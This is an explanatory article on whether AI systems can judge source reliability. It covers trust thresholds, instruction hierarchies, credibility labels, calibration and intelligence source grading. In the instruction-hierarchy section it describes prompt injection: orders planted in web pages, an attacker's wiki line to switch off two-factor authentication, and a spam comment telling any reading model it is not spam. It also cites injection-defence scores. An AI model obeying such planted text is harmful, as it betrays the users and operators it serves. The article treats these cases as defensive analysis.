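# Trust thresholds and truth filters: can AI systems tell which sources deserve trust?

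## What is the difference between following a trust setting and judging a source?

An AI system that answers questions gets nearly everything it states from outside sources, such as news sites, encyclopaedias, scientific papers, company databases and measuring instruments. Some of these supply far more false claims than others. The people who run the system can either tell it in advance how far to trust each source or leave it to work out which sources deserve trust.

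Suppose a travel company runs a chatbot on a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from huge amounts of it. The company instructs the chatbot to trust site A, a national travel directory, and to distrust site B, a page that residents of one island maintain. A customer asks which day the island ferry runs in winter. Site A lists Saturday and site B lists Sunday. The chatbot follows its instructions and answers Saturday, but the ferry runs on Sunday.

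The chatbot applied its trust setting correctly, but the customer still missed the ferry. Some definitions help explain what went wrong. A *source* is whoever or whatever a claim comes from: a person, an outlet, a website, a document, a database, or an instrument. Its *reliability* is how often its claims on a given kind of question are true, so one wrong ferry day proves very little. Suppose someone checks 100 winter timetable questions against the ferry operators' own records and finds that site A has 55 right and site B has 90. Then B is the more reliable source on winter timetables, even if A is much better on hotel prices. *Credibility* is how reliable somebody judges a source to be, and that judgment may be badly wrong.

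An *assigned trust level* is a rank or score that the system receives from outside and should apply as given, such as 0.9 for A and 0.3 for B. A *trust threshold* is a fixed minimum score that a source, or the claim itself, must reach for the system to accept the claim. With a threshold of 0.7 for sources, the system accepts everything from A and rejects everything from B. Over those 100 questions, it accepts 45 false answers and rejects 90 true ones.

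The company presumably wanted a *truth filter*, an ideal system that judges claims for itself, letting true ones through and stopping false ones. Today it would accept site B's answer of Sunday, and tomorrow it would accept site A's answer to a question that B got wrong. No real system does this perfectly, but a trust threshold can look like a truth filter as long as the scores happen to be right.

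### Obeying, recognising, and acting on it

The ferry case combines three distinct abilities: obeying a trust level, recognising which source is more reliable, and basing the answer on that judgment.

The chatbot can follow an instruction about which site to trust, but we don't yet know whether it can recognise the better source, because the company never asked it to. If asked directly which site is more likely to have current ferry times, it might well pick B because islanders use the ferry and their page is dated last week. That would be a real but limited success. If the instruction were removed and the chatbot were given both pages, it might still answer Saturday, perhaps because A's page came first or was more detailed. Its opinion of the two sites would then have no effect on its answer.

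A correct answer doesn't prove that the model judged the sources, either. The model may have learned about the Sunday sailing in training, and would then have answered Sunday even without site B. To find out whether the answer depends on a judgement about sources, an experimenter has to keep the claims fixed and change who makes them, for instance by swapping the two sites' names and dates so that the directory now lists Sunday. If the answer doesn't change, it probably didn't depend on the model's view of the sources.

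Good judgement can also get in the way of obedience. A model that recognises site A as unreliable might override its instruction and give the right answer about the ferry. The company might still object, because it may have had a reason for the setting that the model couldn't see, such as the fact that any stranger can edit site B. AI developers give their models trust rankings partly for security reasons like this. So we can infer little about the other two abilities from a high score on one.

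### What a model learns in training and what it looks up

A language model gets information from training and from *retrieval*. During training, a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. Facts are stored in those numbers as a result, mostly without a record of which document they came from. Retrieval happens later, when someone asks a question and software searches the web or a database and adds what it finds to the model's input. The software can also include a retrieved page's address, author and date.

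A model can often inspect the source of something it has just looked up, but it can rarely trace a belief it acquired in training back to its source. The texts given to a model can also contradict each other or what it learned in training, which researchers call a *knowledge conflict*.

### Why anyone has to rely on sources

Nobody can check enough claims directly to avoid having to decide which sources to trust. We learn history, science, politics and most of what we know about one another from what other people tell us. Philosophers call this testimony, and they have long disagreed about what entitles us to believe it.

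The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), held that trust has to come from experience. In his view, we believe witnesses only because we have usually found that their reports match the facts, and we give no weight to the word of a notorious liar. A wise man, he wrote, "proportions his belief to the evidence". A hundred cases on one side and fifty on the other leave us in doubt, while a hundred cases with a single exception justify fairly strong assurance.

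Thomas Reid, in his *Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), argued that people trust naturally and that experience later restrains this trust. If trust grew out of experience, he argued, small children would trust least and the wisest adults most, but we observe the reverse. He also thought it would be ruinous to require reasons before believing, because most people could not find reasons for even a thousandth of what they hear, and nobody could teach a child who waited for them.

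The modern versions of these positions are called reductionism and non-reductionism, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes the problems with each. Reductionists require positive reasons for thinking a speaker reliable, and those reasons must not themselves rest on testimony. This leads to a regress, because if I check Alice's word against Bill's, and Bill's against Carly's, I eventually either come back to Alice or need yet another person. Some reductionists reply that I only need grounds for trusting this speaker on this occasion. For example, if a friend has often told me about new pets, I can check what they say by going to see the puppy. Non-reductionists hold that we may believe what people tell us unless we have reason to doubt it, and their critics object that this would permit believing an anonymous blogger we know nothing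 about.

Even very young children are less gullible than Reid supposed. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) reviewed studies in which two-year-olds often tried to correct statements they believed were false, and three-year-olds preferred informants who had been accurate before. These findings don't undermine Reid's other point, that nobody could begin by demanding reasons for everything.

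The reductionist view is awkward for a language model because nearly all of its evidence is testimony, including its evidence about who tells the truth. It can't observe things directly, so it has to check testimony against more testimony. This regress is less severe for a system with tools, which might run code to see whether it works or take a reading from a sensor, but even that system can check ferry timetables and most history only against more text.

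We don't need to settle this dispute to choose between site A and site B. A default of trust doesn't help when two sources contradict each other, because it favours both equally and they can't both be right. We then need evidence about the sources.

### Five kinds of evidence about experts

Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked what evidence of this kind a layperson could have. His novice faces two people who both claim expertise but contradict each other, and doesn't know the subject well enough to decide the question alone. A language model is an unusual novice because training usually leaves it with some opinion of its own on the subject. Still, Goldman's five kinds of evidence apply well to models, and for each we can ask what evidence a model has.

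The experts' *arguments* are the most obvious evidence to examine, but they consist largely of statements that only another expert could check. The novice can still watch how the debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other never manages to, that is some sign of superior expertise, even to a listener who can't assess the answers. Goldman was much warier of relying on quickness and smoothness, which a well-coached witness can have without knowing much. A model is fairly well placed to judge arguments in some respects, since it can take in the full written text, handle a good deal of technical vocabulary and, with the right tools, redo a calculation. But writing can also be polished without being well informed, and retrieval often supplies only an excerpt, which may omit the decisive rebuttal.

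*Agreement by other experts* is easy for a novice to count, but it adds evidence only if those experts are more likely to agree with the first expert's truths than with the first expert's mistakes. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. However many followers there are, their agreement adds nothing to the guru's own word. Even without perfect copying, a second opinion adds no evidence if the second expert agrees with the first 80% of the time when the first is right and also 80% of the time when the first is wrong. A model has access to more opinions than any human novice, but usually to very little information about who copied whom, so it may be unable to tell whether ten search results that list the Saturday ferry all come from site A.

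*Appraisals by third parties* include ratings, academic degrees and professional licences. Goldman treated these as another form of agreement, because the people who certify an expert are mostly confirming that the expert shares their methods and basic beliefs. Training data contains plenty of this material for well-known sources, such as reviews, biographies and articles about newspapers. It contains far less for a page about one island's ferry, and models often can't verify that the doctor named at the top of a website wrote what is on it. The assigned trust level is also a third-party appraisal, made by the travel company when it scores site A at 0.9. A system that judges sources can weigh that score along with everything else it knows, whereas a system that only follows the setting treats the score as final.

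Evidence of *interests and biases* is often the easiest kind for a layperson to get, and it can be informative. Goldman cited a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions about the drug, compared with 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. A model can use a funding statement or an ownership record when one is in its input or was common in its training data. It will miss an interest that nobody disclosed, and it may miss a disclosed one if the retrieved passage omits the disclosure. Goldman worried more about biases that run through a whole field, because the other experts a novice might consult would share them. A model that learned the subject from that field's publications has the same problem, possibly in a worse form, because its own answers are based on those publications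 too.

That leaves the *track record*, which Goldman thought might be the best evidence. He argued that novices can check it without being experts themselves, because a claim that is out of a layperson's reach at one time can be obvious at another. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in the next century, but anyone standing there on the day can see whether the forecaster was right. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something about the subject. Once novices have verified a few experts this way, they have better grounds for trusting the people those experts train or recommend. But the record is often unavailable when it's needed. A juror, for example, can't leave the courtroom to research a witness's past predictions.

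Models are in something like the juror's position, for a different reason. The training data may contain both old forecasts and their outcomes, but they are scattered, and training doesn't tally them for each source. Unless its developers give it some form of lasting memory, a model that site A misled on Monday has no record of that on Tuesday. Engineers could keep a record outside the model by logging each source's claims and scoring them once the facts are known. This would be easy for ferry times but much harder for questions whose answers never become obvious to everyone, which are often the questions where we most want an expert.

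### Who is speaking and what they are saying

Four of Goldman's five kinds of evidence are mainly about the expert, while the fifth, arguments, also lets the novice assess what the expert says. Sperber and colleagues built their account of human trust around this distinction between assessing the speaker and assessing what is said. They use *epistemic vigilance* for the mental mechanisms that guard people against misinformation, and they see it as the opposite of blind trust, so people can be vigilant and still trust. Vigilance towards the source means judging whether the speaker is competent and whether she intends to share what she knows. A speaker may meet one of these conditions but not the other, and the judgment can change with the topic. For example, an art dealer may be an excellent guide to Japanese prints in general but not to the one she is selling.

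Vigilance towards the content means checking whether a claim is believable, whoever makes it. A contradiction is unbelievable even from someone you trust completely. More often, people compare a claim with the few beliefs it brings to mind. If you think Gil is a doctor and Lucy tells you that he is 22, you have to become less confident either in Lucy or that Gil is a doctor, because medical training takes too long for both to be true. Which one you doubt depends on how much you trusted Lucy and how sure you were that Gil was a doctor.

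As that example suggests, the two kinds of vigilance affect each other. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, gave participants short claims, some expected and some surprising, from sources of high or low standing. For example, the surprising claim that valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough came from either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. The source's standing affected how much a claim changed participants' beliefs, and participants also revised their opinion of the source according to how expected the claim was. Formal models of reliability make the same two-way adjustment.

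An AI system can therefore choose sensibly between two documents without judging their sources at all. A chatbot that picks Sunday because it fits what it learned in training is checking the content, and would have picked Sunday whatever the source. This works well while what the model learned is accurate. But if the ferry moved from Saturday to Sunday after the training data ended, the model will have learned Saturday, and the same check will make site B look less credible because it is up to date.

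## Who sets the trust levels that AI systems follow, and what do they secure?

The travel company in the ferry example chose its own scores for the two sites, but it built its chatbot on a model that a separate developer had trained. That developer had already taught the model to follow the company's instructions over a customer's requests or anything written on a web page. So the chatbot works under two sets of trust levels, the developer's for whose instructions to follow and the company's for whose information to accept.

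### Ranking who may give instructions

Developers began ranking instructions for security reasons. A language model receives the company's instructions, the customer's question and any retrieved web pages as text, and it may follow an order in any of them. Attackers exploit this by planting orders in web pages or documents, a technique called *prompt injection*. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace et al., 2024) compared the models of the time to a computer that gives every program full control of the machine. Operating systems solved that problem by giving programs different privileges. The paper proposed an *instruction hierarchy*, in which a model defers to the more privileged instruction whenever two conflict.

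Their version had three levels, and they trained GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, on artificial conflicts between them. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the method to five levels and gives more weight in training to violations near the top. The two extra levels raise the number of pairs that can conflict from three to ten.

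OpenAI publishes its ranking in the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) gives every instruction a level of authority. Root rules come only from the Spec, and nobody can override them. Below them come system rules, which OpenAI can vary between products, then instructions from developers (companies, like the travel firm, that build on the model), then requests from users. Guidelines rank lowest and give way to context, so a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing.

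Search results, other tool outputs, attached files and quoted text have no authority by default. If one of them contains an order, the model should treat it as information about that text and continue with what the user asked for.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* puts more emphasis on good judgement in situations that a model's instructions don't address. The blogger thezvi compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged, though manipulation by third parties is now one of three named sources of risk.

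The model still has to use judgment when applying this ranking, because users can give authority to a source that otherwise has none. In one example from the October 2025 Spec, an employee asks the assistant to follow the security instructions on the company's internal wiki, but an attacker has added an instruction to switch off two-factor authentication. OpenAI wants the model to notice that this is an odd request from an IT department and to check with the user before acting. The model should also consider where a file came from. An instruction file in the user's working folder probably deserves more trust than a stray text file in the downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none. OpenAI advises developers to describe each tool in enough detail for the model to make these distinctions.

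Anthropic's equivalent document is *Claude’s Constitution*, published in January 2026. Claude, Anthropic's model, takes instructions from three kinds of *principals*: Anthropic, the operators who build products on the model, and users. Documents, search results and tool outputs aren't principals. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take their presence into account, but it has no duty to follow them.

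Under the constitution, Claude may reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but it should be sceptical of low-quality websites. Anthropic may add more specific guidance on how to weigh search results of differing reliability. However, it generally prefers to cultivate good judgement and explain its reasons, and uses firm rules only for a limited set of cases.

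### Authority to instruct and credibility to inform

Both companies therefore distinguish authority from credibility, though the word "trust" can mean either. *Authority* is the right to tell the model what to do, and a source can have it without being credible, or vice versa.

The islanders' page has no authority over the chatbot, but its information about the Sunday ferry is correct. A customer who writes "the ferry goes on Saturday, so find me a hotel for Friday night" can ask for a hotel but is wrong about the ferry. A good assistant would point out the problem before searching, then let the customer choose the night. Under OpenAI's rules for this case, which are in a different part of the Spec from the ranking, the model shouldn't change its position on a factual matter just to agree with the user. An August 2026 update, recorded in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), clarified how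 the model should handle false or unsupported premises.

This separation means that a model can follow the ranking of instructions perfectly and still believe a lie. In another of the Spec's examples, a developer asks the model to classify comments as spam or not. One comment advertises a digital coin and tells any language model reading it that the comment is definitely not spam. This is a false claim rather than an order, so a model that believed it would give the wrong answer without having obeyed anyone it shouldn't. Similarly, a website that lists the wrong ferry day gives the chatbot false information but no instructions to refuse.

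Credibility and authority also respond differently to evidence. If site B gets 1,000 ferry times right, the chatbot should rely on it more for ferry times, but it still shouldn't follow the site's instructions to issue refunds. A source becomes more credible by being accurate, but its authority depends on its role, such as being the paying customer or the company that runs the service. It is therefore reasonable to fix authority in advance, but much less reasonable to fix credibility that way.

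The travel company's trust setting awkwardly combines an instruction with a factual claim. The company is entitled to tell the chatbot to trust site A over site B, but its position doesn't make site A more reliable. Under the October 2025 Spec, the model should generally follow a developer's instruction. OpenAI also compares the model to a conscientious employee, who may politely push back but respects the final decision. Such a chatbot might follow the setting and answer Saturday, but also mention that the island's own page lists Sunday, unless the company had forbidden it from doing so.

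When nobody has ranked the sources, the model has to rank them. For factual questions, OpenAI asks its models to give evidence-based information from reliable sources and to emphasize the positions with the strongest scientific support. This instruction doesn't list reliable sources, so the model has to assess which ones qualify.

### Lists, tiers and labels

Companies that don't want to rely on the model's judgment can assign trust to the information itself. The crudest way is to list sites. The search software can return pages only from sites on an allowed list, or from any site except those on a blocked list. Because the software enforces the list, the model never receives the excluded pages and can't use them, whether or not it would obey an instruction to ignore them.

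A purpose-built collection of documents works much like an allowed list. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI introduced versions of its models for healthcare developers in November 2026. With web search switched on, these models can search a dedicated index of medical evidence and cite what they find. Whoever decides what goes into that index strongly influences the answers. If the index lacks an important trial, a model that relies only on the index can't make up for the gap by judging the remaining studies well.

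*Source tiers* are less drastic. The operator ranks sources, and the software might search official timetables first, then news sites, and then forums only if the higher tiers have nothing. The island page could still supply an answer, but only when the national directory had no winter timetable. If the directory's timetable is wrong, tiers and lists give the same bad result.

A third option is to send the model every document with a *credibility label*. The label could be a number, like the company's 0.9 and 0.3, or simply "high" or "low", and it might come from the company, the search provider or an outside organisation that rates news outlets. Labels keep information that a list would discard, so the model can alert the user when a low-rated page disagrees with a high-rated one. But the company has to define the labels and rely on the model to use them properly. A label of 0.3 might mean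 that the model should ignore a page, or only that it should prefer another page when the two conflict. Setting the threshold for accepting a claim is a separate problem.

Models don't necessarily use such labels well without training. In *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 and Mistral models to use them, a skill they called *credibility-aware generation*. Each document in the training examples had a credibility label, and each answer came with an explanation that took the labels into account. They then tested the models on general questions, questions whose answers change over time, and questions where some documents contained misinformation. The trained models did better than other retrieval-based models, and flawed documents disrupted them less. These models are several generations old, so the result mainly shows that training can teach a model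 to use labels. Since the labels were supplied with the documents, we learn little about whether the models could have judged the documents' credibility themselves.

### How consistently models obey

Recent models follow the ranking of instructions very consistently, though they do worse when a conflicting instruction comes from outside the conversation. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reported OpenAI's October 2026 figures for GPT-6 Sol. The model scored 99.99% on direct attempts to override the ranking and 97.13% on indirect ones, which arrive in external content such as a web page. If each score is the share of test cases handled correctly, the model failed about once in 10,000 direct cases and once in 35 indirect ones. These test cases are attacks, so the second figure doesn't mean that one ordinary web page in 35 would take control of the model.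 But an assistant that reads hundreds of pages a day has many more chances to encounter an attack than one that only answers its user.

*SpecEval* (2025) tested obedience more broadly, checking 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements about how the developers wanted their models to behave, including how to rank instructions. It used each developer's own models as judges, on the reasoning that a model should at least follow its developer's rules when judged by that developer's models. Compliance still differed by up to 20% between developers. Those models are now more than a year old, but OpenAI said in October 2026 that its current models don't yet fully reflect the updated Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

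None of these figures measures whether a model can recognise a reliable source.

### The errors that perfect obedience leaves

Suppose a system faces 1,000 questions. For each one, it retrieves two contradictory documents, one right and one wrong, and a label marks which one to trust. If 10% of the labels mark the wrong document, a system that always follows them gets 900 answers right and 100 wrong. Making the system better at following labels cannot remove those 100 errors, because they come from following incorrect labels.

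Following labels more reliably does help a system that sometimes ignores them. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong across 1,000 questions, and the system follows its labels 97% of the time and otherwise picks the other document, whether or not the label is correct. It will get 873 answers right by following correct labels and another 3 by ignoring wrong ones, for a total of 876. Following every label would add 24 correct answers. Cutting the share of wrong labels to 5% would add 47, even if the system still ignored 3% of its labels. At that stage, the company would do better to put its effort into checking the labels.

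If the model is instead allowed to overrule labels that it thinks are wrong, it can add more errors than it removes, even with seemingly decent judgement. For example, a model that catches 60 of the 100 bad labels and wrongly overrules 10% of the 900 good ones removes 60 errors but adds 90. It ends up with 130 errors, compared with 100 if it had followed every label. To reduce the total while catching 60 bad labels, it has to wrongly overrule fewer than 60 of the good ones, or less than about 7%.

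This requirement becomes stricter as the labels get better. If only 1% of them are wrong, the same model corrects 6 answers and makes 99 others wrong. So a model with real but imperfect judgement can improve results when the labels are careless, but make them much worse when the labels are careful. Before a company lets its model overrule the labels, it needs at least a rough idea of how often the model is wrong and how often the labels are.

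These sums count each wrong label as affecting one question, but a label usually belongs to a source that supplies many answers. A travel company might score 500 sites and get 450 right, which is also a 10% error rate. If the national directory is one of the other 50, and customers ask about ferries all winter, far more than 10% of the answers could be wrong. The directory was wrong 45 times in the ferry example's check of 100 timetable questions. If nobody needs the mislabelled sites, the errors may do no harm. The company therefore needs to know how much each source is used as well as how many labels are wrong.

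### Why assign trust levels anyway

When an error comes from a label, somebody can find it. After several customers have missed the ferry, an employee can open the settings, see that site A has a score of 0.9, compare the site with the ferry operators' records and lower the score. This corrects every later answer that depends on the score. If the chatbot had preferred site A because of something it picked up in training, the company would have no such score to look up. It could ask the model for its reasons, but the explanation might not match what produced the answer.

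Assigned levels are also predictable. A hospital that restricts its assistant to a reviewed medical index knows before anyone uses it that no answer about a dose will cite an anonymous forum post. It can show the index to a regulator or its own doctors, who can object to particular entries. Someone is also responsible for the index. If the hospital bought its ratings from an outside firm, the firm is responsible for the ratings and the hospital for choosing the firm.

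Anthropic generally prefers judgement to rules, but it gives much the same reasons in favour of rules. They are more transparent and predictable, make violations easier to spot, and make it harder to manipulate a model into behaving badly. But the people who write rules often fail to anticipate a situation, and a model that follows rules rigidly can produce poor results. Anthropic thinks rules make most sense when errors would have severe consequences, when there is reason to doubt that the model's judgement is robust enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would give people an incentive to manipulate the model.

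By those standards, the case for a fixed ranking is strongest for instructions. Attackers have an incentive to make a web page look as if it came from the user, and a model that could be persuaded that it did would make the attempt worthwhile. Outsiders can also test models against a published ranking, as *SpecEval* did, and OpenAI has released its own test suite, which *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes. The case is fairly strong for medical sources too, because mistakes there can be severe. It is much weaker for ferry times, where an error does less harm, the facts change every season, and the best source may be a page unknown to the people who set the ranking.

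Audit and accountability only help if people use them. If a company scored its sources three years ago and hasn't looked at them since, its scores are transparent but outdated. One reasonable arrangement is for the model to follow the scores but alert an employee who can change them when any look wrong. The chatbot would still have told at least the first few customers Saturday, but each time it would have recorded that the island's page contradicted its answer. The employee could then check the scores that drew the most reports against the ferry operators' records.

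## When does a credibility score match how often a source is right?

To check the company's scores against the ferry operators' records, the employee first needs to know what a score of 0.9 means. The most useful reading is that 90% of the claims with that score are true. A scorer is *calibrated* if the same holds for every score, so that a claim with score *s* has probability *s* of being true, or P(true | score *s*) = *s*. The travel company's scores are far from calibrated. It gave site A 0.9 and site B 0.3, but site A had 55% of its timetable answers right and site B had 90%.

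### Why calibration isn't enough

Suppose 70% of a large batch of claims are true, and two people score them. Ann gives every claim 0.7. Ben gives half of them 0.95 and the other half 0.45, and 95% of the first half and 45% of the second turn out to be true. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only Ben's scores help someone choose between two claims, because Ann's are all the same. Ben's scores have *discrimination*, which means that true claims tend to get higher scores than false ones. Researchers often measure discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen true claim outscores a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Ann gets 0.5, which is no better than guessing, and Ben gets about 0.80.

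The *Brier score* reflects both qualities. It is the average squared gap between the score given to each claim and the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false). A lower Brier score is better. Ann's squared gap is 0.09 on true claims and 0.49 on false ones, so her Brier score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Ben's squared gap averages 0.0475 on the half of the claims he scored higher and 0.2475 on the other half, so his Brier score is 0.1475. Someone who didn't know which claims were true and gave each one 0.5 would get 0.25. The travel company's scores for its two sites get 0.41, which is much worse than if it had scored both sites 0.5.

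A third scorer, Cara, sorts the claims into the same halves as Ben but scores them 0.6 and 0.5. Her Brier score is 0.21, the same as Ann's. Cara's ordering is as good as Ben's, so anyone with enough checked claims can correct her scores by reading 0.6 as 0.95 and 0.5 as 0.45. Ann's scores can't be corrected this way because she doesn't separate the claims at all. Since the Brier score doesn't distinguish these two problems, calibration should also be measured separately. The usual measure is *expected calibration error*, which is calculated by grouping the claims by score, finding the gap in each group between the average score and the share that are true, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. Ann and Ben both get 0, and Cara gets 0.20.

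### Why one number per source misleads

A score can be calibrated over everything a source publishes and still be wrong for every question people ask the source. Suppose a site gets 95% of hotel prices and 55% of ferry times right. If the checked claims are split evenly between the two, the site is right 75% of the time, so 0.75 is a calibrated score. Customers who rely on that score will trust the site too much about ferries and too little about hotels. If 80% of the questions in winter are about ferries, the share of right answers falls to 63%, although the site hasn't changed.

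Reliability also depends on the type of claim. A newspaper may report accurately what a minister said but often be wrong about what the minister will do next. Reliability changes over time too. A timetable that was right in November may be out of date by February.

A separate score for each topic, type of claim and period would help, but each score would rest on fewer checked claims. A hundred checked claims spread evenly over ten topics leave ten for each, and a source that gets 8 out of 10 right could be right 60% of the time or 95% of the time on that topic. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) point out in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* that a website about medicines deserves more trust on medicines than on films, but that nobody has large-scale reliability data by source and type of claim.

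The claims that people check aren't a random sample. Suppose an outlet publishes 1,000 claims and 950 are true. Fact-checkers look for suspicious claims, so they might examine 40 of the 50 false ones and only 60 of the true ones. The outlet's record would then show 60% right when the real figure is 95%. The record can also overstate accuracy if the only claims anyone can check are ones that are easy to get right, such as dates and addresses.

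A credibility score also depends on which version of a claim gets checked. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) gives the example of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, whose initial plans were valid for 40 of 100 problems. After a loop of checking and revision, 88 were valid. The 88 describes the whole loop, so using it as GPT-4's score would make the model look more than twice as reliable at planning as it is. Similarly, scoring a newspaper on its corrected archive would overstate how often its first reports were right.

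Srba, Razuvayevskaya and Leite (2026), in *A survey on automatic credibility assessment using textual credibility signals*, reviewed 175 papers on systems that automatically combine signals such as bias, subjectivity and persuasion techniques into one credibility label or score. A score of 0.8 from such a system can be read as an 80% chance of being right only after somebody has compared the system's scores with outcomes, and even then the comparison may not hold for other sources. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) examined a popular collection of real and fake news on which detectors do extremely well. A single field in the data revealed every answer. Removing that field and two other leaks lowered performance by only 1.21 points, because editorial habits still identified the publishers. Performance fell when the publishers and topics changed, which suggests that the detectors had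 learned to recognise sources and subjects instead of truth. This is a flaw in the collection, and better detectors may well be possible.

### How intelligence officers grade sources

Intelligence services routinely grade their sources, and many use the *Admiralty code*, which Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) trace to the 1940s. Each report gets a letter for its source and a number for its information. The letters run from A, "completely reliable", to E, "unreliable", and the numbers from 1, for information that other sources confirm, to 5, "improbable". F means that the source can't be judged, and 6 means the same for the information. Having separate grades for this is an advantage over a single score, because 0.5 could describe either an unknown source or one that a thousand checks have shown to be right half the time.

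Officers are supposed to choose the letter and the number independently. But in a field exercise that Baker and colleagues described in 1968, 87% of the ratings were matching pairs such as A1, B2 or C3, and 74% of all ratings were B2. When so many reports get the same grade, the grades have much the same weakness as Ann's scores.

In *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, Samet (1975) asked 37 US Army captains who were finishing an intelligence course how likely a report with each grade was to be true. For a "fairly reliable" source, the average answer was 57%, but individual answers ran from 40% to 80%. The captains disagreed most about E1, information that other sources confirm but that comes from an unreliable source, with answers from 35% to 100%. They agreed far more about how to rank the grades than about the probability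 each one implied. The average correlation between two captains' rankings of the 25 grade combinations was 0.89.

Samet repeated the tasks two weeks later and found each captain's numbers fairly steady. Kelly and colleagues, who have since given rating tasks to 74 analysts and 175 non-experts, view his results less favourably. The captains had also chosen the likelier of two reports in a series of pairs. In about a third of cases, their choice contradicted their own probabilities, or they had given both reports the same probability. In 2023, Mandel, Irwin and colleagues found that analysts' judgements were steadier when the two grades agreed, as in A1, than when they clashed, as in A5.

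About three quarters of Samet's captains treated the letter rating the source as a clue to the number rating the report. That broke the rules, but Samet thought it reasonable, because when nothing else is known about a report, its chance of being true is the reliability of its source. He suggested giving each report a single probability and keeping a separate track record for each source, perhaps divided by category of information.

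These studies test whether officers' ratings are consistent with one another's and with their own, but not whether the ratings match events. A service could apply the code with perfect consistency while its "usually reliable" sources were right half the time. Samet expected "formidable problems" in getting officers to give probabilities that matched outcomes, and proposed training them with feedback.

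### Model confidence when documents conflict

Researchers have measured calibration against outcomes much more often for language models, but usually for a model's confidence in its own answers. Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, gave six open-weight models (models that anyone can download) 920 yes-or-no health questions. Each question came with a web page that supported the right answer, a page that contradicted it, both, or neither. The researchers took each model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". These are the averages:

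| Pages supplied | Share of answers correct | Calibration error | Brier score | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.824 | 0.151 | 0.157 | 0.665 |
| Correct page only | 0.916 | 0.057 | 0.068 | 0.813 |
| Wrong page only | 0.425 | 0.456 | 0.474 | 0.477 |
| Both, correct page first | 0.825 | 0.084 | 0.134 | 0.754 |
| Both, wrong page first | 0.714 | 0.168 | 0.230 | 0.654 |

When the models saw only the wrong page, they would have had a far better Brier score if they had reported 50% confidence every time. Their confidence no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones. When they saw both pages, calibration error doubled if the wrong page came first, although the evidence was identical. Swapping the order of the pages changed 11% to 25% of the answers, depending on the model.

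Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, asked four small open models to state their confidence as a percentage, and found average calibration errors above 0.4 when the models used retrieved passages. In a controlled test of two of the models, adding contradictory passages to a correct one raised calibration error by about a third. Average confidence barely changed, so a user would have had no warning. Adding irrelevant passages made the models more confident.

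Liu and colleagues improved calibration by training models on about 2,000 examples. Under one of their rules, a model should fall back on what it learned in training when retrieved passages contradict the truth, since it can't reliably tell which passage is right. The rule is sensible for a model that can't judge sources, but it fails when what the model learned is out of date.

The type of tool also affects how confident a model is in its wrong answers. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured the confidence of Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from 2024, on questions it got wrong both with and without tools. On one set of general questions, its average confidence rose from 0.88 without search to 0.95 after training to use search. On a set of mathematics problems, training it to run code lowered the average from 0.97 to 0.87. A crash or an absurd number is evidence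 that something is wrong, whereas a mistaken web page usually looks like any other page.

Search can improve calibration. Lacombe and colleagues (2025) reported gains on general questions. *TimeSeek* (2026) found that search helped models forecast economic and sporting events but was often neutral or harmful for politics, science and technology.

All the calibration errors above come from models that are small by the standards of late 2026, and the leading models may do better. But other models show some signs of similar problems. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), a Gemini model gave its top confidence rating 91% of the time when a text contradicted what it had learned. Lower confidence predicted following the wrong text in six of the eight models tested, but only weakly. In *Geometric Parrots* (2026), some models that read images as well as text abandoned a correct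 answer after three identical assertions that it was wrong, but no model's average confidence moved by more than 0.08. A model may also detect a conflict and not mention it. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) found that Gemini and two open-weight models flagged conflicts substantially more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave the user.

### Confidence in an answer and estimates of a source

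A model's confidence in its answer can differ widely from its estimate of a source's reliability. Suppose a chatbot correctly believes that each of two independent sites is right about ferry days 90% of the time. One site lists Saturday, the other lists Sunday, and the ferry runs on exactly one of those days. With no other evidence, the chatbot should be only 50% confident in either day. It could also be certain of the day from its training without knowing how reliable either site is.

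Few studies have directly tested whether models' estimates of sources are calibrated. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) comes closest. Potash invented two kinds of sources, careful and careless, and asked seven recent models to estimate the probability that a source was careful from its record on past claims. In one problem, careful sources are right 85% of the time, careless ones 55%, and 65% of sources are careful. If a source got 3 of 5 past claims right, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, gives a 43% chance that it is careful. Its next claim then has a 68% chance of being true.

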